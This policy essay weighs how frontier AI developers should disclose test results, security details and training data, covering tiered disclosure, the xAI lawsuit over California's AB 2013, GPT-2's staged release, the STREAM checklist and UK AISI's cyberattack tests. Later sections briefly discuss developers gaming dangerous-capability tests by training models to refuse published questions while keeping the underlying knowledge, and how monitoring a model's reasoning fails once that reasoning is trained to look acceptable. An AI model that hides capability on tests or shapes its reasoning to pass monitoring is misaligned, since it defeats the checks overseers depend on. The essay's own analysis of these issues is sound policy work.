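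Belfield doubted that keeping data centres secret achieves much. He argued that a cluster drawing a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellite pictures can show its gas turbines or its connection to a power station. He saw even less reason to hide the names of evaluators, since there are few of them and companies usually name them in the system card anyway. If a company named its evaluators before training and said how many weeks they would have, readers could later check whether it kept its promise.

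Security is the clearest case for tiered disclosure. Suppose a company promises RAND security level 4 in its safety framework but has reached only level 3. Under Belfield's split, the public gets an assurance and the government gets a detailed account. An attacker who read the assurance would learn nothing about where to break in. Officials could see the shortfall and challenge the company, or help it, since level 5 demands tighter control of hardware and software and more vetting of staff.

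The public, however, would have only the company's word that its protection was sufficient, and only the officials could tell if the company overstated it. Some companies have published their RAND security level in their safety frameworks, and Belfield would let them continue if it does not raise risk. That seems a sensible middle course, because the level lets readers compare what a company promised with what it did, without disclosing the security measures.

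### Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

Companies can also exchange warnings with one another and with government. Belfield noted that private exchanges between competitors can raise competition law problems, and that companies could reduce these problems by sharing only what is necessary or by going through a third party or a government. The Frontier Model Forum acts as such a third party for its members under the March 2025 agreement described earlier.

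The Forum distinguishes this continuing exchange from the one-way incident reports that laws usually require. The sharing happens before anything has gone wrong and goes in several directions. A developer might tell an agency about a new capability, or about early results from its own attempts to break a model, and get intelligence about attackers in return.

The distinction matters most for near misses and small anomalies. Kolt and colleagues put near misses in the same category as actual harms. The Forum thinks most near misses and anomalies are better shared voluntarily, since broad reporting duties could make serious cases harder to spot among trivial ones. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if regulators expect a finished analysis of the cause. California's SB 53, for instance, allows 15 days to report most critical incidents and 24 hours when there is an imminent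 danger to life.

The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in keeping reporting duties narrow. Their worry about noise is still reasonable. But if near misses reach government only when a company volunteers them, officials will hear most from the companies that are already careful. The Forum says its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it gives no examples. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

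Voluntary promises to governments can be loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise that, if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The paper scored the company 50% on information sharing because of words such as "may" and "aim to".

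### Trusting recipients whom nobody can check

The main objection to tiered disclosure is that the public must trust recipients it cannot check. Officials might be too few to read the reports, too close to the companies to act on them, or eager to use the models themselves. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on regulating frontier AI, warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A confidential report may also be wrong, and Charnock and colleagues admitted that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can examine them.

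They replied that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their public frameworks and reports against them. This is not very convincing on its own, since those documents help only if regulators learn the truth some other way. A stronger reply is that several kinds of recipient can check the company and one another. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed audits and whistleblower protection as well as reports, and Kolt and colleagues would have independent experts advise the government on what developers should report. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, so METR could look beyond what the companies had written.

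Companies that signed an AI accord with the Trump administration agreed at a meeting on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose and pay the auditors, so the public will also have to judge whether the auditors are independent.

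Supporters also reply that the public can be told about a confidential review without seeing all its details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers evaluators who work inside a company, accepts that complete secrecy about a review gives the public no accountability. One alternative it describes is a summary report of what the evaluators examined, what access they had, what they found and what remained uncertain. Even if a contract lets the developer block the findings, it can require disclosure of the review's purpose and dates, so the public at least knows the review took place.

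*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who redact a document record their reasons, and that the strictest requirements apply to claims used to justify releasing a model. Researchers would have to document any exception made on safety grounds. This would make it harder to use danger as a general excuse for withholding information, if someone independent reads the reasons.

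Much depends on who decides which audience can see each fact. Toner and Fist described a registry of frontier models in which developers would report to a regulator, and the regulator would decide what to publish. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to decide until the risks of disclosure are clearer. A regulator has less commercial reason than a company to hide a fact, but it may be just as unwilling to reveal its own mistakes.

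### What would have to be true

Tiered disclosure makes sense only if officials and evaluators need the withheld details, and if those details would help attackers or competitors substantially more than a good summary would. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* gives some reason to doubt that officials and evaluators need them. Participants suggested that the structure of a risk model, meaning how its parts connect, is often more useful to others than the exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. In such cases a developer could publish most of the useful information.

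Developers would also have to give recipients accurate information that they would not publish. A fair test would compare confidential reports with what audits or later incidents revealed, but outsiders usually cannot see those reports.

The recipients would have to keep the information safe, because a database of every developer's weaknesses would be a more attractive target than any single company's files. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments collect only what they clearly need, set rules on how long they keep it and let few people see it. The recipients would also need the staff and authority to act on alarming reports.

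## The case for leaving publication to developers

Supporters of a third view would let the developer alone decide what to reveal, whereas publishing by default and tiered disclosure both give someone else a say. A company knows which details took years of work, and it can often guess which of them would help a thief or a rival. It also hears from customers what they need to know before they build on a model, and customers who cannot get an answer can buy from a competitor. A legislature has to write a single list of topics that applies to every company, and may take years to revise it.

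Supporters object to mandatory publication, partly because a company can publish more later but cannot take back what it has already published. They do not necessarily want secrecy. Developers could still publish system cards and brief officials, and ordinary laws against fraud would still apply to what they published.

### Trade secrets and investment

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a well-known case of a developer deciding what to withhold. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model, trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and other details of its architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the training method and how it had assembled the data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of such large models as its reasons.

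The report still disclosed a lot, including some unflattering information. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. OpenAI warned that the model invented facts, and admitted that it had left one benchmark out of its results because parts of that benchmark had got into the training data by mistake. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits the report with setting a precedent for publishing scores, safety information and limitations together.

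OpenAI published a scientific finding about GPT-4 while keeping secret how much computing power it had used to train the model. It showed that it could forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Its graphs gave computing power only relative to GPT-4's, which was set to 1, so readers could still see how well the forecast worked.

*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized OpenAI's GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture, and could only guess that the model used only some parts of its network for each input. A defender of OpenAI could answer that competitors wanted the same details and would have got them for free.

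xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), has put the investment argument to a court. On 29 December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers of generative AI systems post a "high-level summary" of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily on finding good sources that their competitors are not using. If a company had to name those sources, its rivals could skip the search, and companies would have less reason to search in future. xAI also argued that forcing it to publish a trade secret takes its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

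The best reply is that a company has reason to claim trade secrecy both when it is protecting an investment and when it is hiding poor work. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, therefore argue that companies should not decide alone what to disclose about algorithms that make important decisions. They would weigh the harm to innovation against the benefits, which include the better products that others might build with the information. They would also vary the detail by audience. Companies would first publish error rates, which give away no secrets, and a suspicious pattern, such as far more mistakes about one group of people, would justify demands for more. This approach works well for a hiring tool, because an auditor can count its wrong decisions, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which doesn't make just one kind of decision.

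Their doubt about self-serving claims does apply to GPT-4. OpenAI gave both reasons at once, so readers could not tell whether it withheld its choice of hardware, for example, for safety or for profit. OpenAI seems to have seen some need for outside judgment, since it said it planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. But it would still have made the final decision.

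xAI's argument is strongest for exact sources and methods, which AB 2013 may not require. California's lawyers say that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The district judge had a similar complaint, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him on xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI replied on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

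xAI has also posted a summary. Like OpenAI's, it names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. A competitor could probably copy little from it, but it doesn't help the public much either. Popular AI points out that an illustrator could not use such a summary to find out whether Grok, xAI's model, had trained on a particular drawing. A summary detailed enough to show that would also be far more useful to a rival.

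### Compelled speech

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI argues that California's AB 2013 forces it to speak about how it builds its models. The law lists twelve topics that a summary of the datasets must cover, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by a computer). xAI also claims that California is targeting the data as an indirect way to influence the views that appear in the answers of xAI's models.

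Much depends on how strict a test the courts apply.

| Test | What the law must satisfy | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that purpose tightly | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The district judge |
| The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case | It requires only factual, uncontroversial information, for a good reason and without undue burden | Groups supporting California |

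In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on a law blog, reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, because they help customers choose between products. For example, someone might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He found nothing in the law's wording suggesting that California planned to censor models.

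Bernal's ruling did not declare the law constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stressed in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood, and that later evidence might show that general summaries are of little use to consumers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It could draw some hope from that court's earlier treatment of AB 587, a California law that imposed reporting duties on social-media companies. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recorded, the court concluded that some of those duties probably violated the First Amendment.

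In reply, a non-profit group and 28 scholars and organisations compared AB 2013 to an ingredient-label rule. Their filing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), notes that the law does not ask for the datasets themselves, source code or proprietary algorithms. It gives examples of people with a practical interest in the disclosures, such as parents who want to know whether a chatbot's training data contained child sexual abuse material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* summarises another brief on California's side. The institute, which defends free speech, sees transparency laws as a way to loosen companies' control over information that citizens need.

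The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November 2026, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge to Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. A ruling would decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

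The ingredient-label comparison works best for facts such as where data came from. A risk report requires a developer to judge how likely a disaster is, and experts dispute such judgments. A court might therefore uphold AB 2013 because it demands plain facts, and still have doubts about a law that made companies publish their views on risk. A broad win for xAI could also endanger the disclosure rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to Transformer's July news article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the group behind the ingredient-label brief, told Transformer that he expected the courts to favour California.

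Even if xAI won its free-speech case, the ruling would establish only what American governments may require, not whether developers are better judges than legislators of what the public should know.

### Who bears the cost

Compulsory publication takes up staff time, often from people who would otherwise be testing models or fixing their faults. Lawyers have to check the text because an inadequate summary could bring an enforcement action. xAI argues that vague rules make this worse, since a developer unsure how much detail AB 2013 requires will publish too much as a precaution. Bernal was not persuaded, and noted that xAI had used "dataset", a word it called unclear, without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Enforcement also costs public money, and California's Justice Department has asked for funds to monitor and enforce the law.

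The cost is heaviest for small developers. Writing a report takes a start-up with ten employees nearly as long as it takes a company with thousands, and the start-up has far less revenue to pay for it. Rules that discouraged new companies would protect large ones from competition. Large developers that already publish long system cards would have little more to do, which may make it easier for some of them to support such laws.

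Thresholds are meant to solve this. Anthropic's 2025 proposal, for example, would have exempted start-ups based on their revenue and spending. At first, exempting small developers leaves out little information about the gravest dangers, since the capabilities behind them tend to appear in models that only a few companies can afford to train. The exemption becomes riskier as training costs fall and smaller developers can match the frontier models of a year or two before.

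AB 2013 has no size threshold, and it covers both free and paid systems released since January 2022. It also counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on extra data). Two people who adapt another company's model could therefore have to publish a summary, though they may know little about the data used to train the original. xAI asked whether developers are responsible for systems they license from others, but Bernal left the question open because xAI had not shown that it had any.

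The harms here are different, which is a reason to include small developers. A tiny company's image generator can imitate an artist or absorb personal information just as a large company's can. California could still have required less of small developers, for instance by letting a developer that modifies a model describe only the data it added.

Supporters of disclosure, including Bommasani and colleagues, reply that companies already have much of the information on file. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that AB 2013 imposes no undue burden, citing the cards that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI already publish and a news report that valued the combined SpaceX and xAI at $1.25 trillion. That is a good answer to xAI, but it doesn't address the burden on the two people adapting someone else's model.

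### Release-day and periodic reports

AB 2013 requires a developer to post its summary before it makes a new system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians. Tying duties to a release is convenient because companies already test the model and write a model card then, but they are also in a hurry. If a company can't launch until a document is done, managers will press staff to finish it on time, whatever its quality, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help.

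Some people who want companies to disclose more make the same complaint, and add that much of the danger may come before release, when employees are already using the model and thieves could already have stolen its weights. Under rules tied to release, a model the company keeps for itself would never trigger a report. Such rules also encourage people to think a model is harmless until it is released, and they give a company a small reason to keep its best models private.

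Requiring a report before internal use would match the risk better, but it would add to the rush, and companies would strongly resist describing models they had not announced. The usual alternative is a report every quarter, or within a set time after release, such as a month. Periodic reports can cover unreleased models, at least those that are far more capable than anything on sale and that employees have been using for some time. The company could wait a few months before describing such a model so that the report does not reveal its next launch.

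Periodic reports can come too late for a model that is already in use. If a company reports every three months and releases a model the day after a report, people could use the model for nearly three months before they learn what the tests found. By then businesses may have built products on it, and it would be harder for the company to withdraw the model over a fault. If the company had published the weights, it could not withdraw the model at all. Outside researchers would also lose time to check the developer's claims while the model was new.

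A release-day document also makes the company write down its test results while it can still change its mind. An employee who finds the results alarming can object before the launch. Someone writing the report two months later may be tempted to justify a decision the company has already made.

With periodic reports, the public has to judge a newer model by tests of an older one. This is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the company's safeguards are strong enough for somewhat more capable models, such as those it expects to train in the next six months. If progress speeds up, perhaps because AI systems are doing more of the research, the evidence goes out of date sooner and reports have to come more often.

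One compromise would be a short notice on release day and a full report within a month or a quarter. The notice would list the version tested, the main results on dangerous capabilities, the safeguards in place and any unfinished tests. A company might save unfavorable findings for the full report, so a rule would have to require the notice to include any result that crossed a threshold in the company's own safety framework.

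The weakness of release-day documents is a reason to change the deadline, but it isn't much of an argument for leaving publication to developers. Companies that publish voluntarily usually do so on release day too, and are just as rushed.

### What developers would publish unprompted

The third view depends mainly on developers publishing enough when no law requires it. The GPT-4 report gives it some support, since OpenAI volunteered poor exam results and known faults, but OpenAI also withheld nearly everything about how it made the model. Recent documents are weaker evidence of what companies would do by choice, because several laws now require some of the same disclosures. Better evidence would come from what developers outside those laws publish, or from whether companies publish less where a court suspends one of them.

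The view also assumes that customers will press for whatever the public needs to know. xAI told the court that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about technical details of its training data. If so, AB 2013 does little for consumers, but customers also will not push companies to publish those details. Many of those with the most at stake may never have been customers, such as an artist whose drawings went into the training data or a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help.

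## Which published details could help attackers or competitors

People on every side of this debate make claims about what attackers or competitors could do with published details, often without saying which details they mean. Two questions make these claims easier to test: how much would a detail add to what a capable adversary can already find, and how much would it help outsiders check the developer?

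A developer should publish details that greatly help outsiders check its claims but give attackers or competitors little help, and withhold details that do the opposite. If a detail would greatly help both groups, the developer can look for a version that keeps most of its value for checking, such as a sample question with the name of a virus removed, or it can give the full detail to officials or vetted evaluators.

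How much a published detail helps an attacker or competitor depends on what they already know or can find out. A criminal or a rival company can read the scientific literature, pay for access to the model, test it, and compare it with models that anyone can download. A rival can run most public benchmarks on a competitor's product, so hiding those scores protects very little. But a guide that gathers scattered public facts might help a beginner who could never have collected them, even if it is no use to a virologist. This matters most in biology, where one of the main fears is that AI will help beginners.

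### GPT-2, 2019

The best-known experiment in withholding a model began with OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI did not release the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications". It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text.

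In February 2019, OpenAI published a research paper about GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions. It released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It then released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

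Outside partners did some of that analysis. Researchers at Cornell had people rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The average ratings out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for their ideology. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not know of every threat.

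The delay did not stop capable groups for long. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. A spammer without a laboratory would have had to wait for someone to publish the weights. Opinion on the delay was divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on the fast.ai website, set out the case for release because that side had received little careful attention, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had been wrong. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

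GPT-2 is weak evidence about the risks of publication for 2026 models, though people sometimes cite it as proof that such fears are overblown. OpenAI made its statement about misuse on the day it released the full model, so it had only seen public use of the smaller ones. The feared harm was persuasive text, which people can also write by hand. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 2026, which GPT-2 could not do. A frontier model also costs far more to copy now, so keeping its weights private holds back more adversaries, and for longer. Most importantly, OpenAI withheld weights, so the episode isn't evidence about whether an attacker gains anything from a published test score.

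A smaller decision from 2019 is closer to today's disputes. OpenAI also published a program that detected text from the full GPT-2 about 95% of the time, although it recognised that adversaries could use the program to learn how to evade detection. Researchers needed something to study and improve, and OpenAI thought 95% was too low for anyone to rely on the program alone. Publishing a weak defence like this is easier to justify than publishing a strong one.

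### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test is about, the scores that would suggest the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
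| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the form of the answers, who wrote and checked the answer key, and who or what did the grading |
| Elicitation (getting the model's best performance) | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and time the model had |
| Performance | Average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
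| Baseline | How human experts did, who they were, and how long they had, or another comparison with an explanation |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast for the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results, and any notable disagreements |

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. STREAM covers only fixed sets of questions, not open-ended attempts to break a model or trials that compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Its scores depend on the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer can get full marks for a bad test by describing it well enough for readers to see that it is bad.

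McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid asking developers to publish anything hazardous. Their examples of information that could be dangerous to publish are detailed accounts of how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, detailed information on critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A developer can black out most of a sample question if the rest still shows how hard it is. It can also leave a sensitive detail out of the public report without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as UK AISI, and publishes that body's statement about what it saw.

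Elicitation methods are the hardest details to publish safely. Good prompts, extra tools or several attempts can make the same model perform much better, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which a single method raised a model's score enough to rival that of a significantly larger one. Readers need to know which methods a developer tried, because a test that used few of them may have missed a danger. But complete instructions would also help a criminal get more out of the model. STREAM therefore requires a list of the methods, and allows an outside body to vouch for the parts that are too sensitive to publish.

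Most of what developers leave out is much less sensitive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or an account of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

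In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct option per question. When SecureBio, which created the test, used a harder version that required the model to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Knowing the question format would not help a terrorist, but here the format changed the apparent result from no progress to considerable progress. Google's report left out human experts' scores. Compared with those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly match them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

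The same problem extends well beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results on all kinds of tests. Of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt's wording or the maximum answer length. Safety can explain few of these omissions, since most of the tests were not about dangerous subjects.

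### Sorting one biology test

Suppose a developer has a fictional test called the Laboratory Troubleshooting Test. Each of its 100 questions describes a biology experiment that went wrong and asks what the scientist should change. Twenty biologists with doctorates, who have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI, score 48% on average. Before testing the model, the developer decides to add stronger safeguards if the model matches their average. With its safeguards off, the model scores 54%. It does worst on questions that depend on reading a photograph. When the developer switches the safeguards back on, they block all but four of the questions.

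In the table, "withhold" means leaving something out of every report, including the one for officials. The developer still keeps a secure record that an inspector could examine.

| Detail | Publish | Officials only | Withhold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name and who wrote the test | | | It doesn't help an attacker, and readers will notice if the developer later drops the test |
| Question count | 100 | | | It shows how far luck could have moved the score |
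| Human baseline | The 48% average, and the biologists' number, qualifications, time and tools | | Their names | Readers need to know what "expert" means, but naming the experts could expose them to pressure |
| Score | 54%, with the margin of error | Scores by topic | | Scores by topic would show an attacker where the model is most useful |
| Threshold | 48%, the date the developer chose it, and what happens above it | | | A threshold chosen after the test could be set to suit the result |
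| Sample questions | One typical question, with the organism and key materials blacked out | All the questions and the answer key | The model's full answers to the most hazardous questions | One example shows the difficulty, and extra copies of good answers would add to the danger |
| Observed failures | Weak on photographs | The particular errors that limited its help on hazardous topics | | A list of errors would tell an attacker what to check |
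| Safeguards | The general types, and the result that four questions got through | The kinds of question that got through, and the date of the repair | The exact wording that works, until the developer has fixed the flaw | Officials must know that the flaw exists, but most don't need a working copy of it |

The number of questions is one of the more useful details. With 100 questions, a score of 54% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so the model might be a little worse than the experts or much better. With 2,000 questions, the margin would be about two points and the model's lead would be fairly clear. A reader told only that the model scored "above the expert average" could not distinguish these cases, though a cautious developer would treat the threshold as crossed in both.

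Publishing the score could do harm by drawing attention to the model, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attention hazard. A would-be attacker might learn from a result above expert level which product to try. But the attacker would get much the same hint from the developer's new safeguards, and can compare products by asking each of them a few questions. The worry is greater if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone could then strip out the safeguards. The score is then a reason to hold back the weights, since publishing them and hiding the score would leave the danger in place.

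A developer could publish some observed failures and withhold others. Reporting that the model struggles with photographs is useful to customers and scientists, and an attacker would discover it quickly anyway. But a list of the wrong steps in its answers about a dangerous organism could let an attacker correct those answers and rely on them.

Doing this sorting before the test would also keep the developer from using safety as an excuse to omit an embarrassing score.

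### Counting completed cyberattacks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is a good example of a government body publicly reporting a dangerous capability. AISI tested the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, on simulations of longer attacks and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. The model was also the first to complete a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

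AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. It completed the 32-step attack, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI reported 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI published a chart of the average number of steps each model completed against the number of tokens it used, from which readers can roughly estimate how much computing an attack would take.

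These figures leave out the flaws the model exploited, the commands it ran and the wording of AISI's prompts. An attacker who reads "6 of 10" learns that the attack is possible but still has to carry it out. Defenders can use the same fact, for example to justify spending more on protection. Readers can also compare the count with the next model's.

AISI also published the test's main limitation, that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Leaving that out would have made the model look more dangerous than AISI had shown it to be. According to The Decoder, AISI is building harder tests that include active defences.

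Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. By the usual calculation, a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds 6 times could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. So the results don't prove that the newer version was better at "The Last Ones", although its success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests an improvement. AISI published the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

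These results matter because people disagreed about Anthropic's claims. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on the model, sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. AISI's results give the sceptics some support, since GPT-5.5 scored 3 in 10, the same as Mythos Preview's first result. But outsiders cannot rerun the simulation, and have to trust that AISI ran it well.

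### Security measures

Network layouts, the names of security suppliers and lists of unfixed flaws should be shared with officials at most. These details would help a thief, and few members of the public could use them to judge whether a design is safe. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that giving outside evaluators even high-level information about security architecture creates a risk.

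Secrecy protects less when the attacker is strong. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they try to design systems that stay secure as long as the keys remain secret. A foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights can probe the company's network, recruit an employee or study its suppliers, which journalists and customers can't do. So a company that hides its poor security may fool the public for years but a serious attacker only briefly.

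Some companies already publish their RAND security level. They could also publish the date of their last outside security test, whether the testers reached the model weights, and how many serious faults have gone unrepaired for more than three months. A high number of unrepaired faults might encourage attackers a little, but they could not learn from it how to get in. The public would also learn about a problem that the company might otherwise play down. Once a company has repaired a fault, it can often publish the details too, as software firms do.

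Other industries give some reason to be suspicious when companies withhold information. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Merck could not have claimed that hiding the data protected the public, because nobody could have used them as a weapon. An AI company can make that claim about its security information, and sometimes it will be right, which makes a false claim harder to spot.

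### Gaming a published test

Publishing even a harmless test can make its scores unreliable. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may memorize test answers that appear there, and its score would then be a poor measure of its ability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Disclosing the overlap would help readers interpret the scores and would be almost useless to an attacker, although measuring it might require searching an enormous collection of text.

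Cofone and Strandburg studied a different kind of gaming, by people such as loan applicants who learn how an algorithm judges them. They don't count it as gaming if an applicant uses the information to become more creditworthy. By the same distinction, an AI model's higher score on a biology test is gaming if the model memorised the answers, but not if it got better at biology.

Developers have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Memorised answers would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of safety. But a developer could cheat by training the model to refuse or forget the published questions while leaving the rest of its dangerous knowledge in place. McCaslin and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, so a low score after such training could be badly misleading.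 Publishing a threshold also tempts developers to keep adjusting the test until the score lands just below it.

The usual remedy is to keep most of the questions private, but this can leave readers unsure what the test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 gave results for a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether answering them took simple facts or reasoning and planning. The study of the three 2025 reports argued that publishing a single example keeps much of the benefit of a secret test and gives outsiders a good idea of what it measures. A developer could also ask an outside body to hold a second set of questions that the developer has never seen. If the model does much better or worse on that set, something is probably wrong with the first.

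Fear of gaming can justify keeping test questions private, but it doesn't justify hiding the number of questions, the score or the grading method, since none of these would help a model memorise an answer. Cofone and Strandburg warn that organisations can use the fear of gaming, like the trade-secret argument, to hide their bad decisions.

### Copying by competitors

Rivals gain little from most test reports. They gain much more from information that lets them reproduce a model's abilities cheaply, such as the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer. When OpenAI launched its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A rival that collects enough complete examples of a model's reasoning can train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In January 2025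 the Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation to train smaller models on the reasoning of its own R1 model.

Hidden reasoning is also valuable for checking a developer. *Expanding External Access* explains that reading a model's reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether the model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it was refusing to help. The reasoning can also reveal dangerous intentions that the final answer leaves out. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit this evidence.

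Developers have reasons besides commercial advantage to hide a model's reasoning. The reasoning may contain dangerous information that the model correctly leaves out of its answer. If every user could see it, the developer would also have a reason to train the model to write more presentable reasoning, and that training would make the reasoning worse evidence of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, saying it wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable.

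Secrecy about a model's design can also fail because some developers let customers or evaluators see log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. If a company sells access to log-probabilities, its rivals may already be able to learn some of what it refuses to publish.

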